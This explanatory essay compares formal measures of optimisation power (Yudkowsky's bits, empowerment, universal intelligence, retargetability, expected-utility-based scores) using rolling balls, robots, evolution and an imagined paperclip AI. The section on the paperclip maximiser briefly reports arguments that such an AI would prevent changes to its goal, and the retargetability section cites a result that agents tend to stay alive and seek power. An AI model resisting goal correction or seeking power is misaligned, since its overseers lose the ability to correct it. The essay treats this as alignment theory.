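One participant in the 2012 discussion would not have given gravity a score at all. They treated optimisation as a complicated hypothesis, which water would support if it avoided local low points and made its way to the lowest place on Earth. Water's actual behaviour fits a simpler hypothesis, the law of gravity, which also explains the motion of the planets. The participant therefore favoured the simpler explanation, while leaving a tiny probability that the water is optimising.

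A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* came close to the same view by comparing a stone rolling down a hill with a program that finds the best path through a maze. We can predict where the program will finish more accurately than which way it will turn at a given junction, but that is not always true of the stone. The reader wasn't sure this settled the matter, and it doesn't for every hill. The stone's resting place is easier to predict than its bounces in a smooth bowl, but it may not be on jagged ground with hundreds of hollows.

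The reader who called gravity weak accepted that it is an optimisation process only in a technical sense and isn't worth the name in ordinary speech. This reader had some intuitions that gravity and Clippy differ in more than degree, but decided on reflection that those intuitions were wrong.

Altair, by contrast, treats optimisation as a weaker condition than agency, met by balls rolling into basins and probably by solar flares. He expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents, but thinks they will be easier to understand once people agree on a framework for optimisation. In his example, space probes land all over a planet hidden by fog, and most of them then move a long way and gather in clusters. The planet turns out to have huge craters, and the probes have rolled to the bottom. Altair counts a crater as a very simple optimising system.

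According to Kosoy's review, an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This requires learning, which a crater can't do and Flint's definition doesn't mention. Kosoy warns that worrying about optimisation in general would put AI in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. This is a good reason not to treat every optimiser as the same kind of threat, but it doesn't rule out calling a rolling ball an optimiser, which Altair's separation of optimisers from agents already allows.

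The appeal to mechanics is right about prediction, but a better explanation doesn't change the score, because the ball in the hollow is still lower than a stuck ball would probably have been. Altair's use of the word is compatible with both points. How much gravity optimises depends on the target, the baseline and whether one is measuring bits or robustness.

| What one measures | Result for gravity | Is gravity weak? |
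|---|---|---|
| Getting a ball to the lowest cell, on ground with four hollows | 5 bits on average, against an agent's 10 | Yes |
| Getting a ball into any hollow, on the same ground | 8 bits every time, the maximum | No |
| Getting a ball to the lowest cell of a smooth bowl | 10 bits every time, the maximum | No |
| Gathering a gas cloud, against independently scattered particles | About 10⁵⁸ bits | No |
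| Gathering a gas cloud, per particle | 10 bits, against 7.6 for a diving compressor | No |
| Making a star, if "star" and "no star" are equally likely | 1 bit | Yes |
| Gathering a gas cloud, against all equally likely arrangements of gas and radiation | Close to 0 bits | Yes |
| Reaching the bottom of a valley despite disturbances | Recovers from a shove, but not from a barrier | Yes |

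## Testing many targets: value-independent optimisers

Gravity will look powerful on some targets and weak on others. The LessWrong reader who called gravity a weak optimiser in 2012 thought the range of targets mattered too. The reader used the term **value-independence** to mean being equally powerful whatever the goal, whether paperclips, shoes or satisfied humans, and thought gravity lacked it.

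Some targets offer more bits than others, so it is fairer to compare a process's power across targets by the share of available bits it gets, rather than the number. No real process gets the same share on every target. For example, a robot that can carry a ball into a pit may be too weak to carry it up a cliff. A value-independent optimiser is therefore one that gets about the same share on a wide range of targets.

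### Three claims about goals and ability

People often confuse three claims about goals: that someone can give an existing system a new goal, that the system's method would work for other goals, and that clever agents with almost any goal could exist.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls a system **retargetable** if a microscopic change would turn it into an optimising system with a different target. The robot passes this test and the ball in the valley fails it. Flint places a tree between them, because making it grow leaves of another shape would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

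Whether gravity can be retargeted depends on how large a change we allow. In another LessWrong discussion, one reader found it hard to imagine retargeting "downhill" for flowing water, but might have accepted the example of iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath. Another replied that water can already find the low points of any surface someone builds. On the invented ground with 1,024 cells, a person with a digger could send the ball to any cell by making that cell the lowest. But this would mean moving a lot of earth, whereas ten bits in a robot's memory can specify any cell.

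A method can be general even if nobody can change the system's goal. For example, a computer might store its goal on a chip that nobody can alter, but use a planning program that would work just as well on another machine with another goal. By contrast, anyone can change a thermostat's target by turning the dial, but its method works only for temperature.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the **orthogonality thesis**, a claim about which agents could exist. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to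 check what they were. The thesis could be true even if every goal needed its own specially designed machine and nobody could redirect any of them.

Armstrong argues that denying the thesis has implausible consequences. If no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then even a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build one that did. He also argues that someone could connect an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the action that best served its goal. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal.

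The oracle argument also supports the idea that methods are general. Armstrong points out that any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be strange if this skill disappeared whenever the goal changed. This is convincing for systems that plan by making predictions, but less so for processes such as natural selection, which don't. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that humans could build, but don't prove it.

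### Reversing the target

A simple test of value-independence is to turn the ranking upside down. On the rough ground, the ball that rolled into the 64th-lowest cell scored four bits when lower was better. If higher is better, the ball still rolls into the same hollow. Of the 1,024 cells, 961 are at least as high as that one, so its score is now:

−log₂ (961/1,024) ≈ 0.09 bits

An agent that wants the ball as high as possible carries it to the highest cell and scores ten bits, the same as when the goal was the lowest cell. Gravity's average over all four hollows falls from five bits to about 0.1. A ball that sticks where it lands averages 1.44 bits on either ranking, so gravity now does much worse than chance.

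Passing this test isn't enough to show value-independence. A hoist with two buttons, one for the highest cell and one for the lowest, would score ten bits on each target but would be useless to someone who wanted the ball near the northern edge.

Averaging the two scores can also be misleading. In a smooth bowl, gravity takes every ball to the lowest cell, which scores ten bits when lower is better and zero when higher is better. The average is five bits, far more than a blind pick would get, even though the target has no effect on where the ball goes. Scores in bits can't be negative, so the worst possible result on one ranking doesn't cancel the best possible result on the other.

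### Averaging over every ranking

Using every possible ranking removes this advantage if all outcomes are equally likely in the baseline. The following derivation is new but needs only Yudkowsky's formula.

Eight outcomes can be ranked in 40,320 ways without ties. Suppose a process always produces the same outcome, whatever the target. That outcome takes each of the eight places in 5,040 of the rankings, so its average score is the average of the eight possible scores, 1.09 bits. A random pick under a fixed ranking has the same average because it is also equally likely to land in each place. The result also holds for a process that produces several outcomes with different probabilities, as long as those probabilities don't depend on the ranking.

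An agent that can take any ranking as its goal and bring about the top outcome scores three bits every time. The gap is wider with the 1,024 cells, where the agent scores ten bits and any process that ignores the target averages 1.44. An experimenter can test eight outcomes with just eight of the possible rankings if each outcome takes each place once. Repeatedly moving the top outcome to the bottom produces such a set.

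The average is much less useful when some outcomes are far more likely than others. Suppose a region of space has one chance in 1,024 of containing a star in the baseline, and gravity always makes one. Gravity scores ten bits if a star is the better outcome and zero if an empty region is better, so it averages five. An agent that could make or prevent stars on request would also average about five, because it would score ten bits for making a star but only 0.001 bits for preventing one, since the region would almost certainly have stayed empty. The difference becomes clear only when we compare each score with the maximum for that target, which the agent reaches on both targets and gravity reaches on just one, scoring zero on the other.

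Another approach is to check whether the result depends on the goal at all. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines **goal revelation** as the average number of bits an observer would learn about someone's goal by watching what happened. This is zero if the behaviour ignores the goal, and three if an agent reliably achieves whichever of eight equally likely goals it has.

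High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of two goals and uses an interface that achieves the intended one 90% of the time. When it fails, it fails in the same way for both, so an observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal produces the other's result, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. To count as value-independent, a process must change its results when the target changes, and the new results must rank highly on the new target.

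### Splitting one target into many

The reader who had asked for a definition in 2012 objected that anyone could fake "a wide range of targets" by dividing one target into many smaller ones and pointing out how many the process had hit.

This trick works better when the targets overlap. Suppose someone divides the lowest quarter of the rough ground into 256 targets, one for each cell. A ball in the 64th-lowest cell scores ten bits on one target and zero on the other 255, an average of about 0.04 bits. With overlapping targets, a ball that comes to rest 99 metres above sea level can hit "below 100 metres", "below 101 metres" and any number of similar targets with higher limits.

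The other participant replied that dividing a narrow target doesn't make it a wide range, any more than investing each dollar separately in the same company makes a diversified portfolio. This is right, and one can make it precise by counting only targets that exclude one another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of this kind, called **individual power**, which Heitzig developed with another researcher, Potham:

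individual power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

Here *C*(*g*) is the probability that a person would achieve goal *g* if they pursued it, and the sum is over a list of goals. The full version can also give less credit for slow success. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values favour a few reliable abilities over many unreliable ones.

The measure is meant for people who work with an AI, but it can also be applied to the ball. Let ζ be 1 and let each of the 1,024 cells be a goal. A robot that can put the ball in any cell achieves every goal with probability 1, so its power is log₂ 1,024, or ten bits. Gravity's probability of putting the ball in a given cell is the same whatever the goal, and its probabilities for all the cells add up to 1. Gravity's power is therefore log₂ 1, or zero bits. Dividing the ground into smaller cells doesn't raise it, because the probabilities still add up to 1.

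A weaker form of the objection still holds. Suppose a machine always puts the ball in the lowest cell but can choose among a million positions within it. If each position counts as a goal, the machine has about 20 bits of power, twice as much as the robot. Someone still has to decide which differences between outcomes matter, just as they do when choosing a coarse-graining.

### Universal intelligence

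*Universal Intelligence*, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), gives the best-known measure of performance over many targets. It informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Building a goal into an agent would limit it to that goal, and a dog or a cat wouldn't understand a goal explained in words. Legg and Hutter instead send the agent a number, called a reward, that shows how well it is doing. The environment determines what earns a reward, so changing the environment can change the goal.

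They then add up the agent's results over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, and 20 extra bits of complexity reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

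Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, because it plays only chess and chess has a small weight. They rank it below a very simple learner that records which actions have brought the most reward after each observation. This learner chooses the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It would lose badly to Deep Blue at chess, but it can make some progress in a great many environments.

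The closest thing to gravity in this framework is an agent that ignores its rewards. In the original version, where rewards can't be negative, such an agent gets a positive score because some environments give rewards whatever it does. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow negative rewards and pair each environment with a twin in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that always repeats one action might gain 0.6 in an environment by luck, but it would lose 0.6 in the twin. Alexander and Hutter prove that if the programming language makes both twins equally simple to describe, these gains and losses cancel and any agent that ignores rewards scores zero.

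This is like reversing the target on the rough ground, except that rewards can be negative, so good and bad results cancel. An agent that reliably earns the worst rewards has negative intelligence on this measure. Alexander and Hutter consider it equally valid to drop the minus sign, since getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test is as hard as getting every question right. Dropping it doesn't change gravity's score, which is zero.

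Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this as a reason for their definition. Gravity scores zero under any weights that count twins equally, but the choice of weights matters a great deal when comparing specialists with generalists. Alexander and Hutter point out that if the programming language made chess very easy to describe, the formula would become a measure of chess ability, and Deep Blue would presumably score very well.

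### Empowerment

One can also ignore goals and measure how many different things an agent could do. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces this idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no wine to open, because it gives them another option.

**Empowerment** is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, give this formula for a single step:

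empowerment = maximum over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*S*; *A*)

*A* is the agent's action and *S* is what it observes next. *I* is the **mutual information** between them, the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. The maximum is over every way of assigning a probability *p*(*a*) to each action.

When each action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results that the agent can bring about and tell apart. A robot that can put the ball in any of the 1,024 cells and see where it went has ten bits of empowerment. If it can see only which half of the ground the ball is in, it has one bit, and if it can't see the ball at all, it has none. In Chen and Prokopenko's example, a box adds to a robot's empowerment only if the robot can both move it and detect where it went.

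Gravity has no alternative actions and no sensors. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same next state, so gravity scores zero, the lowest possible value, even when it gathers 10⁵⁷ particles into a star. Unlike the star's score in bits, which depends on how improbable the result was, empowerment depends on whether gravity could have chosen anything else.

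Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, so it doesn't measure skill. A robot that stands still, or presses its controls at random, has as much empowerment as an expert robot with the same body and sensors. For the same reason, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes empowerment per joule as a measure of control, separate from how efficiently a system learns.

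High empowerment can also be useless. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of the person's controls will work. If the robot activates a board of seven switches, the person can flip one switch or none at each step. This gives the person eight options (three bits) per step and nine bits in total, but the switches don't help with any of the goals. If the robot activates the controls for the goals instead, the person can achieve all four but has only 3.7 bits of empowerment, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches.

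Empowerment and goal revelation can rank states differently even without useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was a possible goal. The same state scored highest on both measures in only 58% of the environments.

### A formal version of retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability for anything whose choices depend on an adjustable input. This input, θ, might be a utility function. The function *f*(*A* | θ) gives the probability of choosing an outcome from set *A* when the input is θ. The process is retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is a way φ of rearranging the input such that, for every θ:

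if *f*(*A* | θ) > *f*(*B* | θ), then *f*(*A* | φθ) < *f*(*B* | φθ)

In other words, the same rearrangement always turns a preference for *A* into a preference for *B*.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man as an example, simplified so that the player either dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If the player maximises a utility function that gives the ghost 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, it heads for the ghost. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's sends the player to that fruit instead. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers, two lead to the ghost and four lead to fruit. Turner and Tadepalli generalise this count to argue that, for most goals, retargetable agents tend to stay alive and keep their options open.

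A player that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, because no change to the input changes its choice. Gravity isn't retargetable either, since changing the ranking of the cells never moves the ball from the low half of the ground to the high half.

But the definition is directional, and gravity passes when the direction is reversed. If the ball never favours the high half, it never needs redirecting from high to low, so it meets the condition automatically. A player that picks at random also passes, because it already chooses fruit two times out of three. Passing the test is therefore not evidence of optimisation power. Retargetability in this sense is a condition for a theorem about how agents tend to behave, and it works poorly as a score.

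The table compares gravity with a robot that can put the ball in any of the 1,024 cells.

| Measure | Does it need a goal? | Gravity | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all rankings | Yes, every possible ranking | 1.44 bits, the same as a blind pick | 10 bits |
| Individual power, with ζ = 1 | Yes, a list of goals | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Universal intelligence, with negative rewards | Yes, in the form of rewards | 0 | Depends on how well it learns from rewards |
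| Empowerment | No | 0 bits | 10 bits, if it can see the ball |
| Retargetability from the low half to the high half | Only an adjustable input, which may be a goal | No | Yes |

### Evolution's built-in target

Evolution is a difficult case because it is clearly powerful but doesn't seem to be value-independent. The reader who wanted a definition in 2012 pointed out that nobody can reprogram evolution to make paperclips. Evolution favours whichever genes do best in their environment, and that target is part of how it works.

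The other participant agreed that evolution has a fixed target if the environment, including other living things, stays constant. This participant suspected that people would be less inclined to call evolution an optimisation process if constant environments were common. Real environments vary, and the traits that evolve vary with them. Sharp eyes help a fish in a clear lake, but Salge and colleagues expect a population that lives in permanent darkness to lose much of its vision.

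This defence is too broad because it would also apply to gravity, whose results vary with its surroundings. The ball goes to a different cell on different ground, but its target is always a low place. Likewise, one can describe evolution's target in both lakes as leaving more descendants.

A stronger reason to separate evolution from gravity is that evolution's method is more general. Breeders can choose which animals reproduce, and programmers use "genetic algorithms" that repeatedly vary a set of designs and keep the best. The same cycle of variation and selection can optimise for almost any criterion, including how many paperclips a machine makes. A breeder only has to judge the animals that are born, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Someone who reshapes the ground to give gravity a new target has to decide the height of every cell, and by then they already know which cell is best.

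Natural selection in the wild is therefore a powerful optimiser with a built-in target, but people can use its method for many others.

### Would a paperclip maximiser be value-independent?

The reader who introduced value-independence thought that Clippy, the imagined AI that wants only paperclips, might or might not be value-independent. People on the forum generally assumed that anything so effective must use general methods, and the reader couldn't remember anyone discussing a powerful optimiser that didn't. Evolution shows that an optimiser can be powerful without a changeable target, so the assumption needs an argument.

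One argument is that making paperclips on a huge scale would require Clippy to adopt many temporary goals, such as mining metal, generating electricity and negotiating with suppliers. A planner that could handle all of these could probably handle many of them as final goals too. Armstrong observes that people's temporary goals are much more varied than their final ones. Someone with a gun to their head might file papers, solve equations or walk dogs, and the threat wouldn't change their abilities. The argument doesn't cover every goal, since Clippy might never need to learn what makes people satisfied.

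Even if Clippy's method were general, people might not be able to give it a new goal. Clippy would make fewer paperclips if it switched to making shoes, so it would have a reason to prevent the change. Armstrong uses similar reasoning to argue that self-improving AIs would try to stop their goals from drifting.

Clippy could therefore fail the tests that gravity fails. If someone asked it for as few paperclips as possible, it would carry on making them and score close to zero. If it ignored rewards, it would score exactly zero on Alexander and Hutter's version of universal intelligence. One reader of Flint's essay made a similar point about people, saying that they could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, so their behaviour alone wouldn't show that they could. Gravity can't put the ball on the highest cell, whereas Clippy could make shoes but won't. Empowerment separates them because it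 depends on what a system could do. It is zero for gravity and would be very large for Clippy.

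## Uncertain outcomes and unequal stakes

On the rough ground with four hollows, a ball that lands at random and rolls downhill scores five bits on average. A machine that always puts the ball in the 32nd-lowest of the 1,024 cells also scores five bits. The heights of the cells, which the score leaves out, determine which of the two gets the ball lower on average. Gravity does better if the lowest cell is a shaft 100 metres deep and all the others are within a metre of one another, because one ball in eight ends up in the shaft. The machine does better if the lowest 64 cells are all about equally low and the hollow ranked 256th is ten metres higher, because gravity leaves one ball in eight in that hollow.

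A process that might lead to several outcomes produces a gamble, and ranking the outcomes often isn't enough to compare gambles. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair gives an example with five states, ranked from A (the worst) to E (the best). One action leads to B 30% of the time and to D 70% of the time. Another leads to A 40% of the time and to E 60% of the time. Which action is better depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B, which the ranking doesn't show.

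The ranking is enough to compare some gambles. A 60% chance of E, with D otherwise, is better than an even chance of each, however large the gap between them. But we can't compare the options by ranking alone in a case like Altair's, where one gamble could lead to either the best possible result or the worst.

### Ten trillion and still three bits

Armstrong showed in 2012 that the score in bits can match the stakes poorly. He used eight equally likely states, as in the earlier table, with utilities from 0 to 7. A process with an even chance of reaching the best state (three bits) or the fourth best (one bit) averages two bits, the same as a process that always reaches the second best.

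If the utility of the best state rises from 7 to ten trillion, that state still scores three bits, and the two processes still tie at two bits each. Yet the gamble is now worth about five trillion on average, while the process that always reaches the second-best state is worth only 6. If the utility of the second-best state then rises to ten trillion minus one, the process that always reaches it becomes worth almost twice as much as the gamble, and the two still tie.

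Altair had the same worry in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). He imagined two processes that reach equally good outcomes, each with the same baseline probability of doing better. The first seems more impressive if it missed only slight improvements while the second missed enormous ones, but both get the same score.

The worse of two gambles can even get the higher score. *Optimisation Measures*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, gives an example with three equally likely outcomes.

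| Outcome | Utility | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.58 |
| Best | 4 | 1.58 |

A process that always reaches the middle outcome has a utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A process with equal chances of reaching the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits. Picking at random from all three outcomes gives a higher expected utility than this gamble, 2.33, but a lower average score, 0.72 bits.

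This happens because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. The middle outcome is three quarters of the way from worst to best in utility, but just over a third of the way in bits.

### Ranking plans instead of outcomes

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky handles uncertain outcomes by scoring plans on their expected utility. For example, a chess player with 32 legal moves who picks the one with the second-best chance of winning would score four bits.

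This works well when there is a definite list of plans. Without one, somebody has to decide which plans to count and how likely each is. Suppose we count every possible gamble over the three outcomes and spread probability evenly over them. A quarter of these gambles have an expected utility of at least 3, so getting 3 for certain scores two bits. Two thirds have an expected utility of at least 2, so the even gamble scores 0.58 bits. The order is now right, but reaching the best outcome for certain scores infinity, because no other gamble is as good. Armstrong noticed this problem with his eight states. He also thought it odd to treat gambles as outcomes, since a probability is supposed to describe our uncertainty about which outcome will happen.

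A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a simpler measure, based on how often the baseline would produce an outcome at least as good as the expected utility the process achieves. If utilities follow a bell curve and the process raises the average by one standard deviation, the score is 2.65 bits. Another reader replied that this was just Yudkowsky's measure, but the two are the same only for definite outcomes, not for gambles. In the example with three outcomes, the simpler measure no longer scores the even gamble above the certain 3, but it still scores them equally, even though the gamble is worse. Both get 0.58 bits because two of the three outcomes are better than 2, the gamble's expected utility, and the same two are at least 3.

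### Measuring utility above the worst outcome

Another approach is to put utilities into the formula. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which gambles someone prefers, so a good measure shouldn't change either.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to satisfy this by measuring each utility from the worst outcome. Where *p*(*y*) is the baseline probability of outcome *y* and *u*(*y*) is its utility, the score for reaching outcome *x* is:

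score = −log₂ [ Σ *p*(*y*)(*u*(*y*) − *u*(worst)) for outcomes at least as good as *x* / the same sum for all outcomes ]

The formula always gives the middle outcome of three a score of zero, although it was meant to give that outcome more credit when it is nearly as good as the best. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so both sums contain only the middle and best outcomes, and their ratio is 1. In the example, the certain 3 scores zero and the even gamble scores 0.40 bits.

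The post also rejects the formula because adding an imaginary disaster changes the score. A terrible outcome with no chance of happening raises the score, although the post says it can make the score as low as you like. Adding an outcome with a probability of zero and a utility of −1,000 raises the score for the best outcome from 0.81 bits to 1.58, and for the middle outcome from zero to 0.58. All three real outcomes are now about 1,000 above the worst, so the differences between them hardly matter and the formula gives almost the same scores as the ranking. The objection is still a good one, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

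One reader suggested measuring from the default outcome instead of the worst. But if "default" means the baseline's expected utility, the gains above it and the losses below it cancel, and the formula divides by zero.

### Utility as the length of a description

An efficient code uses short descriptions for common things. In Morse code, the letter *e* is a single dot and *q* takes four symbols. If a model gives an outcome the probability *P*, the best code for that model describes the outcome in −log₂ *P* bits. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, turns a utility function into a model of this kind by making outcomes with higher utility more probable:

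*P*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / Σ 2^*u*(*y*)

Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average length of a description of the world. For example, a builder who turns timber into a house makes the world shorter to describe in a code designed for a world full of houses.

For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The certain 3 takes 1.64 bits and an even gamble between 0 and 4 takes 2.64 on average, so the certain 3 correctly wins by one bit. If we double all the utilities, it wins by two bits, although nobody's preferences or behaviour has changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that each extra bit in this system is just an extra unit of utility, and the size of that unit is arbitrary.

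A reader of that post suggested that the scale might mean something for real systems, which may choose partly at random and ignore differences below a certain size. Nobody in the discussion knew how to find that size. MacDermott and colleagues faced the same problem of scale in maximum entropy goal-directedness. If they had set β to 1, doubling the utilities would have made the mouse that always finds the cheese seem more goal-directed, raising its average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018. Because they use the best-fitting β, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the score unchanged.

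Wentworth also splits the average length of a description into two parts. One is the entropy of what the process produces, which is lower when the results are more predictable. The other is the **KL divergence** between two probability distributions, the real one and the model. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

This is the average number of extra bits needed to describe results that follow *P* using a code designed for *Q*. It is zero when *P* and *Q* are the same and positive otherwise. In the example, the certain 3 and the even gamble both have a divergence of 1.64 bits from the model, so the gamble's extra bit comes entirely from its unpredictability.

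### The growth rate of expected utility

Altair's 2012 proposal was to measure how fast a process improves expected utility. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he expected optimisers to improve themselves and get better and better returns. After rejecting several formulas, he settled tentatively on:

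score = rate of change of expected utility / |expected utility|

*Optimisation Measures* adapts this to a comparison with a baseline:

score = (expected utility achieved − baseline expected utility) / |baseline expected utility|

For the three outcomes, the baseline is 2.33, so the certain 3 scores 0.29 and the even gamble scores −0.14. Subtracting 3 from every utility changes no preferences but raises the certain outcome's score to 1, while adding 100 instead lowers it to less than 0.01. Using the formula means treating an arbitrary zero point as meaningful, which is also the mistake in saying that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C.

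Altair knew that the formula needed a real zero and suggested that perhaps having no resources counts as zero utility, since an optimiser without any can't do anything. That might suit a company's bank balance, but many goals have nothing to do with resources, and it is hard to see where the zero would be for a ball's height. Altair also disliked the formula's absolute value and the way the score becomes infinite as expected utility approaches zero. One reader rejected the requirement of exponential growth, arguing that expected utility should grow exponentially only if optimisation power does too, so constant power should produce slower growth.

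Readers also suggested dividing the gain by a standard deviation, such as that of utility under the baseline. The certain 3 then scores 0.39 and the even gamble scores −0.20, whatever zero and units we choose for utility. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought this would suit weak optimisers. For strong optimisers, which get close to the best possible result, the reader would divide by the largest possible gain. The best outcome then scores 1, the certain 3 scores 0.4 and the gamble scores −0.2.

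### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

Both of these suggestions are just expected utility with a new zero and new units. *Optimisation Measures* shows that this isn't a coincidence. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down six requirements for a measure:

1. **Continuity.** A tiny change in the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump.
2. **Scale.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
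3. **Translation.** Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the score.
4. **Zero.** A process that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. **Monotonicity.** A process that achieves a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. **Linearity.** The score for a gamble is the average of the scores for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird, but didn't define these criteria formally. By "interesting" they meant that it should lead to insights that are hard to get directly from utilities.

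Yudkowsky's score meets the requirements of scale, translation and linearity, but not the other three. It fails continuity because the best of the three outcomes, with a utility of 4, scores 1.58 bits when the middle one has a utility of 3.999 but only 0.58 bits when the two tie. It fails the zero requirement because a random pick averages 0.72 bits instead of zero. The certain 3 and the even gamble show that it also fails monotonicity.

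The proof that only expected utility meets the six requirements starts with linearity. Let *f*(*x*) be the score for reaching outcome *x* with certainty. Every gamble's score is then an average of these values, so *f* determines the whole measure.

Next, any outcome *x* has the same expected utility as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If *q* is the gamble's chance of the best outcome, its score is *q* × *f*(best) + (1 − *q*) × *f*(worst). This score must equal *f*(*x*). If it were lower, raising *q* slightly would give a gamble with a higher expected utility than *x* but still a lower score, which would break monotonicity. The same argument in reverse shows that it can't be higher.

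In the example, an outcome with a utility of 3 is as good as a 75% chance of 4. Its score must therefore be three quarters of the way from the worst outcome's score to the best's. The same goes for every other outcome, so *f* rises in a straight line with utility. The zero requirement then fixes where the line crosses zero, which gives:

score = *a* × (expected utility achieved − baseline expected utility)

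Here *a* is a positive number that can depend on the baseline and the utilities. The scale requirement means *a* must halve when the utilities double, and the translation requirement means it must not change when they all shift by the same amount. For instance, 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities meets both conditions, as long as the two differ.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel treat this as moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six requirements, but they leave open that a clever choice of *a* might produce one. Such a choice seems unlikely to help compare processes with the same target and baseline, because *a* is then the same for all of them and only changes the units.

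One reader objected to the requirements. For someone who wants money, a menial job may pay more than a successful armed robbery. Monotonicity then gives the job the higher score, although the robbery seems harder. A reply suggested that we might want to credit only useful optimisation, and that a robber who earns little and doesn't enjoy the work hasn't achieved much. The objection applies equally to the original score in bits, since a ranking by income also puts the job above the robbery. Both scores measure how good a result is for the chosen target, so measuring difficulty requires a target that the robbery serves better.

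### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure that gives up linearity. The idea is to find the smallest change to the baseline that would have produced an equally good result. With KL divergence as the size of a change, the formula for a process that raises expected utility is:

score = minimum of KL(baseline ‖ *P*′), over every *P*′ with at least the expected utility achieved

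Suppose there are two outcomes, each with a baseline probability of one half. A process raises the chance of the better one to 75%. The smallest change that does as well is to raise it by exactly that much, so the score is:

½ log₂ (½ / ¾) + ½ log₂ (½ / ¼) ≈ 0.21 bits

With three outcomes, the smallest change that matches the process's certain utility of 3 may be very different from what the process did. Keeping the middle outcome's probability at 1/3, halving the worst outcome's to 1/6 and raising the best outcome's to 1/2 gives an average utility of exactly 3, with a divergence from the baseline of only 0.14 bits. The process's own divergence is infinite, because it removed two of the three outcomes. *Optimisation Measures* calls the unnecessary part of such a change "wasted motion" and does not count it.

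If a process lowers expected utility, the score is negative. Its size is the smallest change to the process's results that would restore the baseline's expected utility. The even gamble between 0 and 4 scores −0.02 bits, so this measure correctly ranks it below the certain 3.

This way of scoring losses is meant for accidental damage. For a process that deliberately makes things worse, the post suggests measuring the smallest change to the baseline that would do as much harm. With two possible outcomes, cutting the chance of the better one from 50% to 25% scores −0.19 bits as an accident and −0.21 bits as sabotage.

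A more serious oddity is that the formula gives an infinite score for raising the chance of the better outcome to 100%. The table compares the measure with the average ranking score and with a version that reverses the direction of both divergences.

| Chance of the better outcome | Average ranking score | Garrabrant's measure | Both divergences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | Infinity | 1 bit |
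| 75% | 0.75 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 bits | −0.19 bits | −0.21 bits |
| 0% | 0 | −1 bit | Minus infinity |

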